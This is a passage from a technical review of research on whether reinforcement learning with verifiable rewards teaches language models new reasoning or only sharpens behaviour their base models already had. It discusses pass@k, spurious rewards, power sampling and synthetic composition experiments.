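Other benchmarks are too easy to reveal a gain. The 7-billion-parameter model from which AceReason and Skywork were trained solved 98 of the 100 problems in AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 when given 8,192 attempts at each, so RL could have added at most two.

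The choice of *k* matters just as much. On the 20-vertex graphs, ProRL leads by 71 percentage points at 256 attempts and by 10 at 4,096. A team that stopped at 256 would report a large expansion, nearly all of which might disappear with a bigger budget. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) counts a problem as new if the base model fails it under the same large budget, so its conclusion would also depend on the budget's size.

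Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. It counts an attempt only if the final answer and the reasoning written before it, the chain of thought (CoT), are both correct. A blind guess at an AIME answer can pass the ordinary test but would fail this one. After revisiting the earlier experiments, Wen and colleagues conclude that RLVR *can* extend the range of problems a model solves, and that it encourages correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the answer.

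Their measure is closer to what most people mean by solving a problem, but it requires a person or another model to judge thousands of written solutions with few mistakes. At high *k*, a judge that wrongly approves one bad solution in a thousand would again count lucky guesses as solved problems. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found that guessing doesn't explain most of the base models' rare successes on the problems they examined. But they checked too few problems to settle which model solves more, so the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

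### Why distillation can add what RL does not

Yue and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's answers help where RL does not. They compared four models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B or closely related to it: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, an RL version and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model solved considerably more problems than the base model, however many attempts they allowed. They conclude that it learned new ways of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

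That comparison used finished models from different projects, trained on different data. Wu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test by training the same starting model on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, once with SFT and once with DAPO's version of RL. The table gives the share of problems solved within 256 attempts.

| Benchmark | Starting model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
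| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

SFT widened the range of problems the model could solve over multiple attempts. It never reduced the total number solved, while RL reduced it on four of the six benchmarks. SFT did lose some problems, including 25 on OlympiadBench, but it gained 49 there. RL made the model more reliable on a single attempt, scoring 85.0% to SFT's 78.2% on MATH500 and 40.8% to 36.0% on Minerva.

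Even this test doesn't give the two methods the same information. SFT sees complete worked solutions, while RL sees only the questions and whether each answer is right. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that distillation and search can increase coverage because they change which solutions are available to learn from, while ordinary RLVR mainly reweights the model's own solutions. The comparison therefore shows that the starting model could learn to solve more problems, but not that imitation could discover those solutions if nobody had them to begin with. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, got some of its own abilities through RL.

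### Could coverage shrink first and grow later?

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the conflicting results by dividing training into two stages. In the first, training reinforces successful steps that the policy already takes often, and coverage may shrink. In the second, once those steps are nearly certain, rare but better ones can start to gain probability from them, and coverage may grow.

They derive the expected change in the score that the network gives each option before the scores become probabilities. When an option's advantage is its reward minus the average reward, their formula reduces to

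$$\eta\,\pi(v)\,[\,r(v)-\bar r\,]$$

where η is the learning rate, π(*v*) is the probability of option *v*, *r*(*v*) is its reward and *r̄* is the policy's average reward. A rare option changes slowly because its probability multiplies everything else.

Suppose a policy has three ways to continue a solution. It uses A half the time, and A leads to a correct answer 80% of the time. It uses B only 1% of the time, although B always works. It uses C the remaining 49% of the time, and C never works. The average reward is 0.41, so A and B are both better than average, but A's score rises about 33 times as fast as B's. Once C has almost disappeared and the policy uses A 99% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. That is slightly more than A's average of 0.8, so A's score begins to fall while B's keeps rising.

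The second stage can be very slow. At the learning rate of 0.1 in Yao and colleagues' toy example, B would need an average of about 2,700 further updates to go from 1% to 50%, or about 25,000 if it started at 0.1%. So the two-stage account supports the ProRL team's argument for longer training, but it also implies that a sufficiently rare step may not recover in any run of practical length.

It also depends on the common method being unreliable. If A and B both always led to a correct answer, they would earn the same reward. Once C was gone, training would not favor either one, and B would stay rare however long training continued.

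There is little evidence that language models go through these two stages. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 7,500 competition problems and compared it with the base model at 256 attempts per problem. The trained model scored 73.3% on AIME 2024 and the base model 66.7%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The two models tied on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. These scores are for a finished model, so they can't show that coverage first fell and then rose.

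Wu and colleagues tracked coverage during training and found that it tended to change in the opposite order. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO for 300 steps. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% in the first half of training, then fell to 66.7% by the end. On OlympiadBench, it dropped from 88.0% to 79.7%. The model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 by step 30, compared with 5 gained and 61 lost by step 300. Three hundred steps may be too few to reach a second stage. ProRL trained for much longer and gained problems, but outside its practice puzzles it still lost more than it gained.

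### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, because researchers need access to both the starting model and the RL model, and enough computing power to sample each thousands of times. The companies behind the strongest models generally don't let outsiders sample the base versions, so outsiders can't check whether a problem that a frontier model solves is one its base model could already solve.

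In their NeurIPS 2025 presentation, Yue and colleagues added a preliminary test of Mistral's Magistral Medium, a larger reasoning model that they described as near the frontier at the time, and found the same pattern. They limited their conclusion to "current RLVR in the open-source community" and suggested that larger models, more varied training or interaction with tools might overcome the limit.

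A larger base model could increase or reduce what RL adds. A stronger base model produces correct answers to more of the hard training problems, so RL has more successes to learn from, but it also leaves less for RL to add on any fixed test. In Wu and colleagues' results, the 14-billion-parameter models lost far fewer problems than the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. Larger models might therefore narrow less, but the comparison can't isolate size because the larger models had different RL training, were given fewer attempts per problem, and weren't tested on LiveCodeBench.

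Frontier models may also be trained differently from open ones. Most of the open models were trained on questions that they answered in one attempt, with a single reward at the end. A model that can run code, read the error and try again receives information that its base model lacked when answering in a single attempt. A fair comparison would give the base model the same tools and the same number of chances to use them, but only the developers can run that comparison on frontier models.

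## How much of the gain comes from behaviour already in the base model?

Counting solved problems shows whether RL helps, but not how it changes a model's answers. Some researchers have therefore compared answers from before and after RL, and others have tried to reproduce the gain with meaningless rewards or with no training at all. Most of their results suggest that RL makes a model rely more on behaviour the base model already showed, but the researchers disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

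### Choosing among formats from pre-training

Companies rarely publish their pre-training data, so outsiders usually can't tell where a behaviour that appears after RL came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pre-training their own small models. The data included three public sets of worked solutions, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The team then applied RL with school word problems from GSM8K.

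A model with 150 million parameters at first used all three formats. Within one pass through the training questions, it was answering almost entirely in TinyGSM's style, and its single-attempt accuracy rose most during the same period. Its pass@64 had fallen slightly by the end.

Switching formats can raise accuracy by itself. Suppose a model uses format A for 30% of its answers and gets half of those right, and uses format B for the rest and gets 20% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 29%. If it used A every time with the same success rate, it would score 50% without getting better at either format.

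RL did not always converge on the most common format or the most accurate one. One small model initially gave 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but RL converged on TinyGSM. Doubling the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training left the starting shares similar, yet RL then converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. In a model with one billion parameters, RL converged on ordinary language, which had been the rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM. The formats were therefore already present in the starting policy, but its initial behaviour did not reliably predict which one would dominate after RL.

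Switching formats explains only part of the gain, because RL also improved a model that had seen only TinyGSM in pre-training and had no other format to switch to. The billion-parameter models also got better at the harder MATH-500 problems after RL on GSM8K. The one pre-trained on all three sets went from 33.4% to 43.8%, and the one whose only worked solutions came from TinyGSM went from 4.8% to 9.6%. RL evidently made familiar methods more reliable, with the largest gains in models that had already seen similar problems.

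Raising the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some of the ordinary-language answers. Single-attempt accuracy ended up about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable. Yue and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not protect variety, possibly in part because they used the weaker setting.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Two models of similar size can respond very differently to the same RL. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

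The team looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, abandoning a failed approach (*backtracking*), setting a subgoal, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before RL began. Qwen's accuracy rose as checking and backtracking became more common, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. RL can only reinforce a habit that appears in a successful rollout. With four rollouts per puzzle, a habit present in one answer in a thousand would appear for only about 0.4% of puzzles.

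To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave them to Llama by fine-tuning it briefly on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After training on examples that included backtracking, Llama improved under RL as much as Qwen had. It did equally well when every example showed the right habits but ended in a wrong answer. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or one padded with placeholder tokens to the same length, left it at about 30–35% accuracy. The improvement therefore can't be explained by extra length alone or by exposure to correct solutions.

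The team also continued Llama's pre-training on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, which was less specific to the game and selected for the four habits. RL then brought Llama to about Qwen's level. A control set of the same size with few signs of the habits gave little improvement.

In these experiments, a small change to the starting policy determined whether RL worked. But Llama got the habits from a stronger model or from selected text that another model had rewritten, so the experiments don't show RL inventing them. They also don't show that RL never could, since the models were small and the runs short. Qwen did change one habit on its own during RL, moving from comments such as "too high" to trying one combination after another until it found the answer.

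### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If RL mainly amplifies existing behaviour, a poor reward might sometimes be enough to improve performance. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that carried little or no information about the correct answer, and measured the gains on MATH-500.

| Reward during training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
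| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the majority of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| Correct answers, with a single training question | 26.0 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Required format only | 13.8 |

Training with random rewards produced about three-quarters of the gain from training with correct ones. The increases and decreases that random rewards cause in each answer's probability should cancel out on average, but GRPO's clipping can prevent this. Clipping limits how far a token's probability can rise or fall. As explained earlier, a very common token can never reach the upper limit, so clipping restricts only decreases in its probability. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common. This model often reasoned by writing code, without running it, and the share of answers that did this rose from 65% to over 90% after training with spurious rewards.

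Similar rewards often failed to help Llama 3 or OLMo 2 models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that random and incorrect rewards did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), however, spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task. That model almost never reasoned in code, so a habit of reasoning in code can't fully explain why such rewards work.

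Memorisation may account for some of Qwen's gains. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared on AIME 2025. On a benchmark free of leaked problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

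Leaked problems don't seem to explain all of the gain either, since Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report that spurious rewards can also help in uncontaminated settings. They also found that clipping makes outputs less varied, but reducing variety is not enough by itself to improve performance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome depended heavily on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. An instruction can apparently bring out useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce.

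Part of the gain may also come from a prompt that lowers the base model's starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the official chat template, the standard wrapping for a user's question, sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team report a 19.4% improvement on MATH-500 from changing only the prompt. RL that starts from a badly prompted model can produce a large gain just by teaching the model to answer in a suitable way.

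Many studies of RLVR, including much of the work by Yue and colleagues, rely on Qwen2.5 models. A large gain on MATH-500 with one of these models is weak evidence that RL taught it new mathematics. The random-reward result doesn't show that RL with correct rewards has the same limits, because random and correct rewards give different results on newer and cleaner tests.

### Sharpening a base model without training

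If RL only makes likely answers likelier, it should be possible to do the same to a base model without training it. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this by sampling whole answers from the *power distribution*:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}$$

Here *p*(*y*) is the base model's probability for answer *y*. With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

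Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. Suppose a solution can start with step A, which leads to one answer with a probability of 40%, or step B, which leads to three answers with a probability of 20% each. A temperature of ¼ raises the probability of each step to the fourth power. The weights are then 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so the solution starts with B about 84% of the time. The power distribution instead raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power. The weights are then 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so the solution starts with A about 84% of the time, because A leads to the most likely complete answer.

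The sum in the formula covers too many possible answers to compute directly, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their sampler writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there. It then keeps either the old or the new version, favouring the one with the higher probability under the base model, and repeats this ten times before writing the next block. On MATH500, this used about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The method needs no reward or correct answers.

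| Model and benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

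Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics with the Qwen models and beat it on HumanEval's programming problems. The GRPO models were trained only on mathematics, so the programming comparison favours power sampling. GRPO had also barely improved Phi-3.5-mini, so it was easy to beat on that model. When models had several attempts at each MATH500 problem, power sampling stayed ahead of GRPO and matched the base model as the number of attempts grew, so it avoided the loss of variety that RL usually causes.

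Low temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that power sampling added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Comparing an RL model with a base model sampled in the ordinary way can therefore make RL look more important than it is. Power sampling depends on the base model giving higher probability to correct answers. If a mistake is more likely than the right solution, both power sampling and a low temperature make the mistake more common.

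Power sampling was slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a version that is 7–40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

### Borrowing the RL model's tokens

The case for sharpening looks weaker on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with GRPO. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, RL raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed how the base model wrote its answers and measured how much of this gain each change recovered.

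Power sampling did not help consistently. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for ordinary sampling and 13.33% for greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.58%, slightly below ordinary sampling and well below the 16.67% from greedy decoding. It also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18% and 27% of the RL gain in three pairs of models.

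Zhang and colleagues sampled their base models at a temperature of 0.6, so their baseline already included some sharpening, which partly explains why their figures are lower than Karan and Du's. The two studies also differed in how much RL lengthened the models' answers. Karan and Du's GRPO model averaged 671 tokens on MATH500, compared with 600 for the base model, while RL in Zhang and colleagues' experiment doubled the average on AIME from 3,248 tokens to 6,504. Sharpening may be a good substitute for RL only when RL leaves a model's way of working mostly unchanged, rather than leading it to reason at much greater length.

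Their main experiment ran the base model and the RL model on the same unfinished answer. At each step, the team compared the two models' most probable next tokens. If these matched, the base model sampled the next token as usual. Otherwise, the program inserted the RL model's most probable token, and both models continued from there. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the RL model, but single-attempt accuracy rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL (with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%).

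Every one of these mixed answers began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, so the team also tested that word alone.

| How the base model writes | Single-attempt accuracy | Share of RL gain | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 10.00% | 0% | 30.00% |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | 35.00% |
| Starts with "Alright", then uses its own likeliest token where the models differ | 14.74% | 51% | 36.67% |
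| Uses the RL model's token where they differ | 18.44% | 90.5% | 43.33% |
| RL model alone, for comparison | 19.32% | 100% | 40.00% |

Forcing the base model to open with a single word recovered about a third of the gain without further help from the RL model. This figure is uncertain, because forcing "Alright, I" instead gave a score of 11.61%, and the base model's own score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% in repeated tests. After the same opening, using the RL model's tokens at certain later positions added another 5.2 points. Using the base model's most likely token at those positions added only 1.5 points, so most of this further gain came from which tokens the RL model chose.

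Making the base model copy the RL model's visible habits lowered its accuracy. The RL model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, but a rule that forced the base model to write "Wait" after certain headings cut accuracy to 4.48%. When the rule also forced "Wait" after an "Alright" opening, accuracy fell to 0.26%. Checking one's work evidently helps only in the right places. In a sample of successful mixed answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and a small share were words such as "Wait".

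The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the RL model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. Choosing one model at random for each whole answer, with the odds set to match the mixture's single-attempt accuracy, gave only 61.45%. The mixture's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. The mixture also ran both models for every token, so it used more computation per attempt than either model alone.

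Lucky guesses could inflate all of these AIME scores, but they probably don't explain the mixture's lead, since the base model gave even more varied final answers and solved fewer problems. The usual pass@k result, in which the base model overtakes the RL model at large k, may therefore understate what RL taught the model. Some of the RL model's choices help with problems that it no longer solves on its own, perhaps because its outputs have become less varied.

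### Do few changed tokens mean that little was learned?

RL could have taught the model a lot even though the figure is only 4%. The mixture's answers average 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 tokens, and each of them influences everything the base model writes afterwards. Similarly, a chess player who got a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 would make nearly all the moves alone, but the advice could still decide the game. You could infer little about how much the grandmaster knew from the small number of moves.

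Most of the 250 tokens may be unimportant changes of wording, but a few important ones would be enough, as in the earlier example of a 20-step problem. Suppose ten matter, and the base model makes each right choice 30% of the time, independently of the others. It would then make all ten in about one answer in 170,000. If RL raised the chance of each right choice to 90%, the model would make all ten in about 35% of answers.

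Some evidence also supports the more modest reading. A classifier that used only the base model's output probabilities could locate most of the positions where RL had changed the next-token probabilities most. The base model was already uncertain at these positions, so RL mainly changed which of the plausible tokens it favoured. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few highly uncertain positions, which occur in clusters. Yet when Zhang and colleagues applied power sampling only at positions their classifier had picked, accuracy stayed at 9.84%, so finding the important positions was easier than choosing the right tokens there.

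The base model also solved more than 60% of the problems within 256 attempts, so for most of them a workable series of choices can't have been extremely rare. Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that RL taught the model to make useful decisions that it seldom made unaided and that simple sharpening did not reproduce. They do not claim that RL created reasoning the base model could never produce.

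### When RL might sharpen and when it might discover

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that RL can either sharpen behaviour the base model already has or discover new behaviour, depending on how developers train the model. They expect it mainly to sharpen when answers are limited to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, the training problems are narrow, and the reward is only 0 or 1. Under those conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat an answer that already succeeds. In their earlier work, a model trained with this kind of RL on 12,000 mathematics problems rarely solved hard problems that the starting model had failed in many attempts. It solved many more of them when trained with rewards for progress at intermediate steps.

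Some researchers expect discovery when RL leads a model to chain skills it already has. Many models are better at checking an answer than at producing one, so they can benefit from checking each try and trying again if it fails. Suppose each try has a 20% chance of success and the model always recognises a correct result. Allowing up to five tries then raises the chance of solving the problem to 67%. Longer answers have room for more tries and earn more reward on average, so RL makes the model more likely to continue after a failure.

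Suppose the base model tries again after only 10% of its failures. On a problem where its first four tries would all fail, it makes a fifth in only one answer in 10,000. If RL raises the chance of trying again to 90%, the model makes a fifth try in 66% of such answers. In this example, the base model could already try, check and start over, but it almost never kept going long enough to solve a hard problem.

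This account fits Gandhi and colleagues' results, since a model that seldom checks or backtracks has little to chain. It also fits a result from Zhang and colleagues, who trained a model using RL with a simple right-or-wrong reward. In tests with a limit of 8,192 tokens, it solved no more problems than its base model in 256 attempts. Setlur and Kumar also point to the growing length of answers during RL in DeepSeek-R1 and other models. Length is weaker evidence that a model has combined its skills in a new way, because answers can also grow through repetition or a change of style.

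## Can reinforcement learning combine known steps into methods never shown in training?

Researchers can't show that a method is absent from a web-trained model's pre-training data, because nobody can search that much text for every possible wording of an idea. To avoid this problem, they can write the data themselves, as Zhao and colleagues did in *Echo Chamber*. Several teams have since used invented languages and operations to test whether RL can combine known steps into a procedure absent from the training data.

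### A language with known rules

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pre-trained a small network on an invented language with 20 letters. Each letter has one to three expansions, which are strings of two to six letters, and no two expansions are the same. In their example grammar, *b* can expand to "sqjg" and *s* can expand to "bb". The network can also reverse an expansion, such as by contracting "bb" to *s*.

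The pre-training text consists of random chains of 5 to 50 such steps. Each line gives a string, the rule applied to it and the resulting string, which begins the next line. The steps don't aim at any goal, and no line applies two rules at once, so the team knows that the data contain no shortcuts.

For RL, a program repeatedly expands one letter into a string and gives the string to the network, which has to contract it back to the original letter. The network gets a reward of 1 if every line has the right format and begins where the previous line ended, and the last line ends with the right letter. The reward doesn't depend on whether the rewrites follow the grammar.

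The network can write at most 256 tokens. At level 1, the shortest solution that applies one rule per line fits within this limit. At level 2 it is one line too long, at level 3 two lines, and so on up to level 5. RL used only problems from levels 1 to 3. Before RL, the pre-trained network got up to 1,024 attempts at each of 16 test problems per level.

| Level | Solved within 64 attempts | Solved within 1,024 attempts |
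|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

After RL, the network solved problems at levels 4 and 5 within 16 attempts. The pre-trained network had failed at those levels in all 32,768 attempts, so its average success rate there was probably below about 1 in 11,000.

The easier training problems produced rewards from the start, so RL didn't depend on a lucky success at level 5. This is an example of the effect described earlier, in which practice on easy problems brings harder ones within reach. But the output limit also matters, because with a higher one the pre-trained network could in principle have solved a level 5 problem by applying one rule at a time. The limit makes shorter procedures necessary, and the experiment tests whether RL can find them.

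### A shortcut worked by hand

Abdulsalam and colleagues knew every rule, so they could classify every rewrite in the network's answers. A *primitive* rewrite applies one rule. A *macro* has the same effect as several rules applied in sequence, and a *parallel* rewrite applies rules to separate parts of the string at once. Any other rewrite is *spurious*, meaning that the grammar doesn't allow it.

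One of their example problems is to contract "bbimrgdg" to *b*. It needs four rules: "imr" contracts to *q*, "gd" to *j*, "bb" to *s* and "sqjg" to *b*. Suppose only three lines fit within the limit.

| Line | One rule per line | With a macro | With a macro and a parallel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg | bbimrgdg → bbqjg |
| 2 | bbqgdg → bbqjg | bbqgdg → bbqjg | bbqjg → b |
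| 3 | bbqjg → sqjg | bbqjg → b | |
| 4 | sqjg → b | | |

The macro contracts "bbqjg" directly to *b*, without writing "sqjg". It is valid because applying the last two rules in turn gives the same result. The parallel rewrite contracts "imr" and "gd" together. Contracting "bbqj" to *b* would be spurious, because no sequence of rules produces that result.

For roughly the first 5,000 training iterations, RL mainly strengthened primitive rewrites. Macros then became more common and outnumbered primitives by about iteration 12,500. Parallel rewrites spread later. By the end, most of the macros in the network's answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints, so the network was evidently reusing shortcuts it had learned and no longer finding each one by chance.

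During RL, the team sampled only from the five most probable tokens at each position. Every shortcut that RL reinforced therefore consisted of tokens that the policy already ranked in its top five, although the full sequence may have been very improbable.

### Learning from failures as well as successes

The team compared GRPO with *rejection fine-tuning* (RFT), which samples answers, discards the failures and applies SFT to the successes. RFT improved faster at first but levelled off, and GRPO overtook it, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. RFT also produced many shortcuts, but most were spurious.

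Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference by looking at how GRPO treats any feature of an answer, such as a particular macro. Suppose *n* of the *G* answers to a problem succeed. The feature appears in *k*⁺ of the successes and *k*⁻ of the failures. Adding up GRPO's advantages over all the answers that contain the feature gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}\right)$$

The square root is positive whenever the group contains both successes and failures. GRPO therefore favours a feature if it appears in a larger share of the successes than of the failures, and discourages it if the reverse is true.

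If two of eight answers succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A macro that appears in both successes and one failure has a total advantage of about +2.9, while a spurious rewrite that appears in one success and five failures has a total of about −1.2. RFT trains the network only on the two successes, so the network learns to copy the spurious rewrite along with the useful steps around it.

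This account leaves out some details of GRPO, and the two methods differ less than it suggests. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that with unlimited samples and very small updates, GRPO and RFT push the policy in the same direction. In the example, the spurious rewrite appears in 75% of all answers but only 50% of the successes, so copying typical successes would make it less common. RFT causes problems when it repeatedly copies a small number of answers, including their mistakes. GRPO can't detect mistakes directly either, so it would reinforce a spurious rewrite that reliably led to the right letter.

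### What pre-training had to provide

The pre-training chains contained both expansions and contractions, and the team varied how strongly the chains favoured contractions. If a string allowed three expansions and one contraction, a weight of 1 gave the contraction a 25% chance and a weight of 4 gave it 57%. A higher weight also made contractions more likely to follow one another. During RL, networks pre-trained with higher weights discovered macros earlier and used more of them. With a weight of 1, macros never became common.

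A control run had about as many contractions as the run with a weight of 2 but fewer in a row, to separate the effect of their number from that of their order. RL on the network from this run produced few macros, much as it did with a weight of 1. Besides knowing each rule, the network therefore needed practice at applying several contractions in succession.

Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pre-training supplies short procedures that RL can compress. Part of the result may also have a simpler explanation. A network that rarely makes several contractions in a row will rarely finish even an easy problem, so it will earn fewer rewards during RL. The order of the steps may have mattered mostly because it determined how often the network succeeded at the start of RL.

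### Shortcuts in Boolean circuits

The letters in the grammar always mean the same thing, so the network could have memorised a list of useful strings. To test this, the team trained Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained language model, to simplify Boolean circuits, which combine true and false values using operations such as AND, OR and XOR. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In one example, the first line computes *B* XOR *B*, and the next computes *A* XOR the result. Solving it one step at a time means first working out that *B* XOR *B* is always false and then that the whole circuit equals *A*, whereas a macro goes directly to *A*.

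The team replaced the operation names with meaningless tokens and changed the variable names in every problem. During SFT, the model learned what the tokens meant and how to remove one operation at a time, but the SFT data contained none of the macros the team later analysed. RL then rewarded correct final answers of at most 128 tokens.

Before RL, the model solved 39 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions fitted within the limit, but it rarely solved problems with longer solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, with 16 attempts, it solved 27 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions were one line too long, 20 of 40 at two lines too long, 6 of 40 at three and 4 of 40 at four. The team checked every line of these solutions and found no invalid steps and at least one macro in each solution.

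| Shortcut | Did RL problems require it? | Correct uses in tests |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The model applied the first two shortcuts to different variables each time, so it had not just memorised strings. Both shortcuts remove a part that is always true or always false, and the model also extended this idea to a new case. It never used the last shortcut, which works for a different reason.

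Qwen3-4B's pre-training data almost certainly covered Boolean algebra, so it may have included these shortcuts in some form. But the last one is a textbook rule called absorption. If RL had only brought out Boolean algebra learned in pre-training, we might expect absorption to appear as well.

### From one function to several

An earlier experiment tested composition in a setting where an output limit was not the obstacle. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented functions that transform strings. For example, if *f* reverses a string and *g* doubles its last letter, then *f*("abc") is "cba" and *g*(*f*("abc")) is "cbaa". The model first learned to apply each function separately. RL then rewarded it for correct answers to problems that combined two functions.

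The model learned to handle new pairs of functions and longer combinations that it had not practised. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% with three functions and about 15% with four. RFT on the same kind of problem did not produce this improvement. The ability also transferred to a different task if the model had already learned that task's basic skills. Yuan and colleagues report that RL on single functions alone made the model excellent at those functions but did not teach it to combine them.

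They also dispute the conclusion that RL only reranks a base model's answers. They argue that extra attempts let the base model catch up with the RL-trained model only on tasks where the base model already does well with many attempts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues object that Yuan's team started from Llama, a large model trained on unknown data. Nested functions are common in computer code and mathematics, so Llama may already have been able to work through them from the inside outwards, even though the specific functions were new. RL could then have strengthened a general ability rather than created one.

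Later experiments have found different requirements for composition. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if SFT had included examples with two parts. Without those examples, RL did not improve the model, even though it could solve each part separately.

Too much imitation of complete solutions may make a model worse at solving unfamiliar problems. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Before RL, one learned the separate skills through SFT, while the other learned complete composite solutions. After RL, the version trained on composite solutions scored higher on problems like those in training (83.75% against 74.85%) but lower on a zero-shot test (17.10% against 36.93%). *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with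 Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that models trained with SFT often reproduce familiar combinations when a problem calls for a new one.

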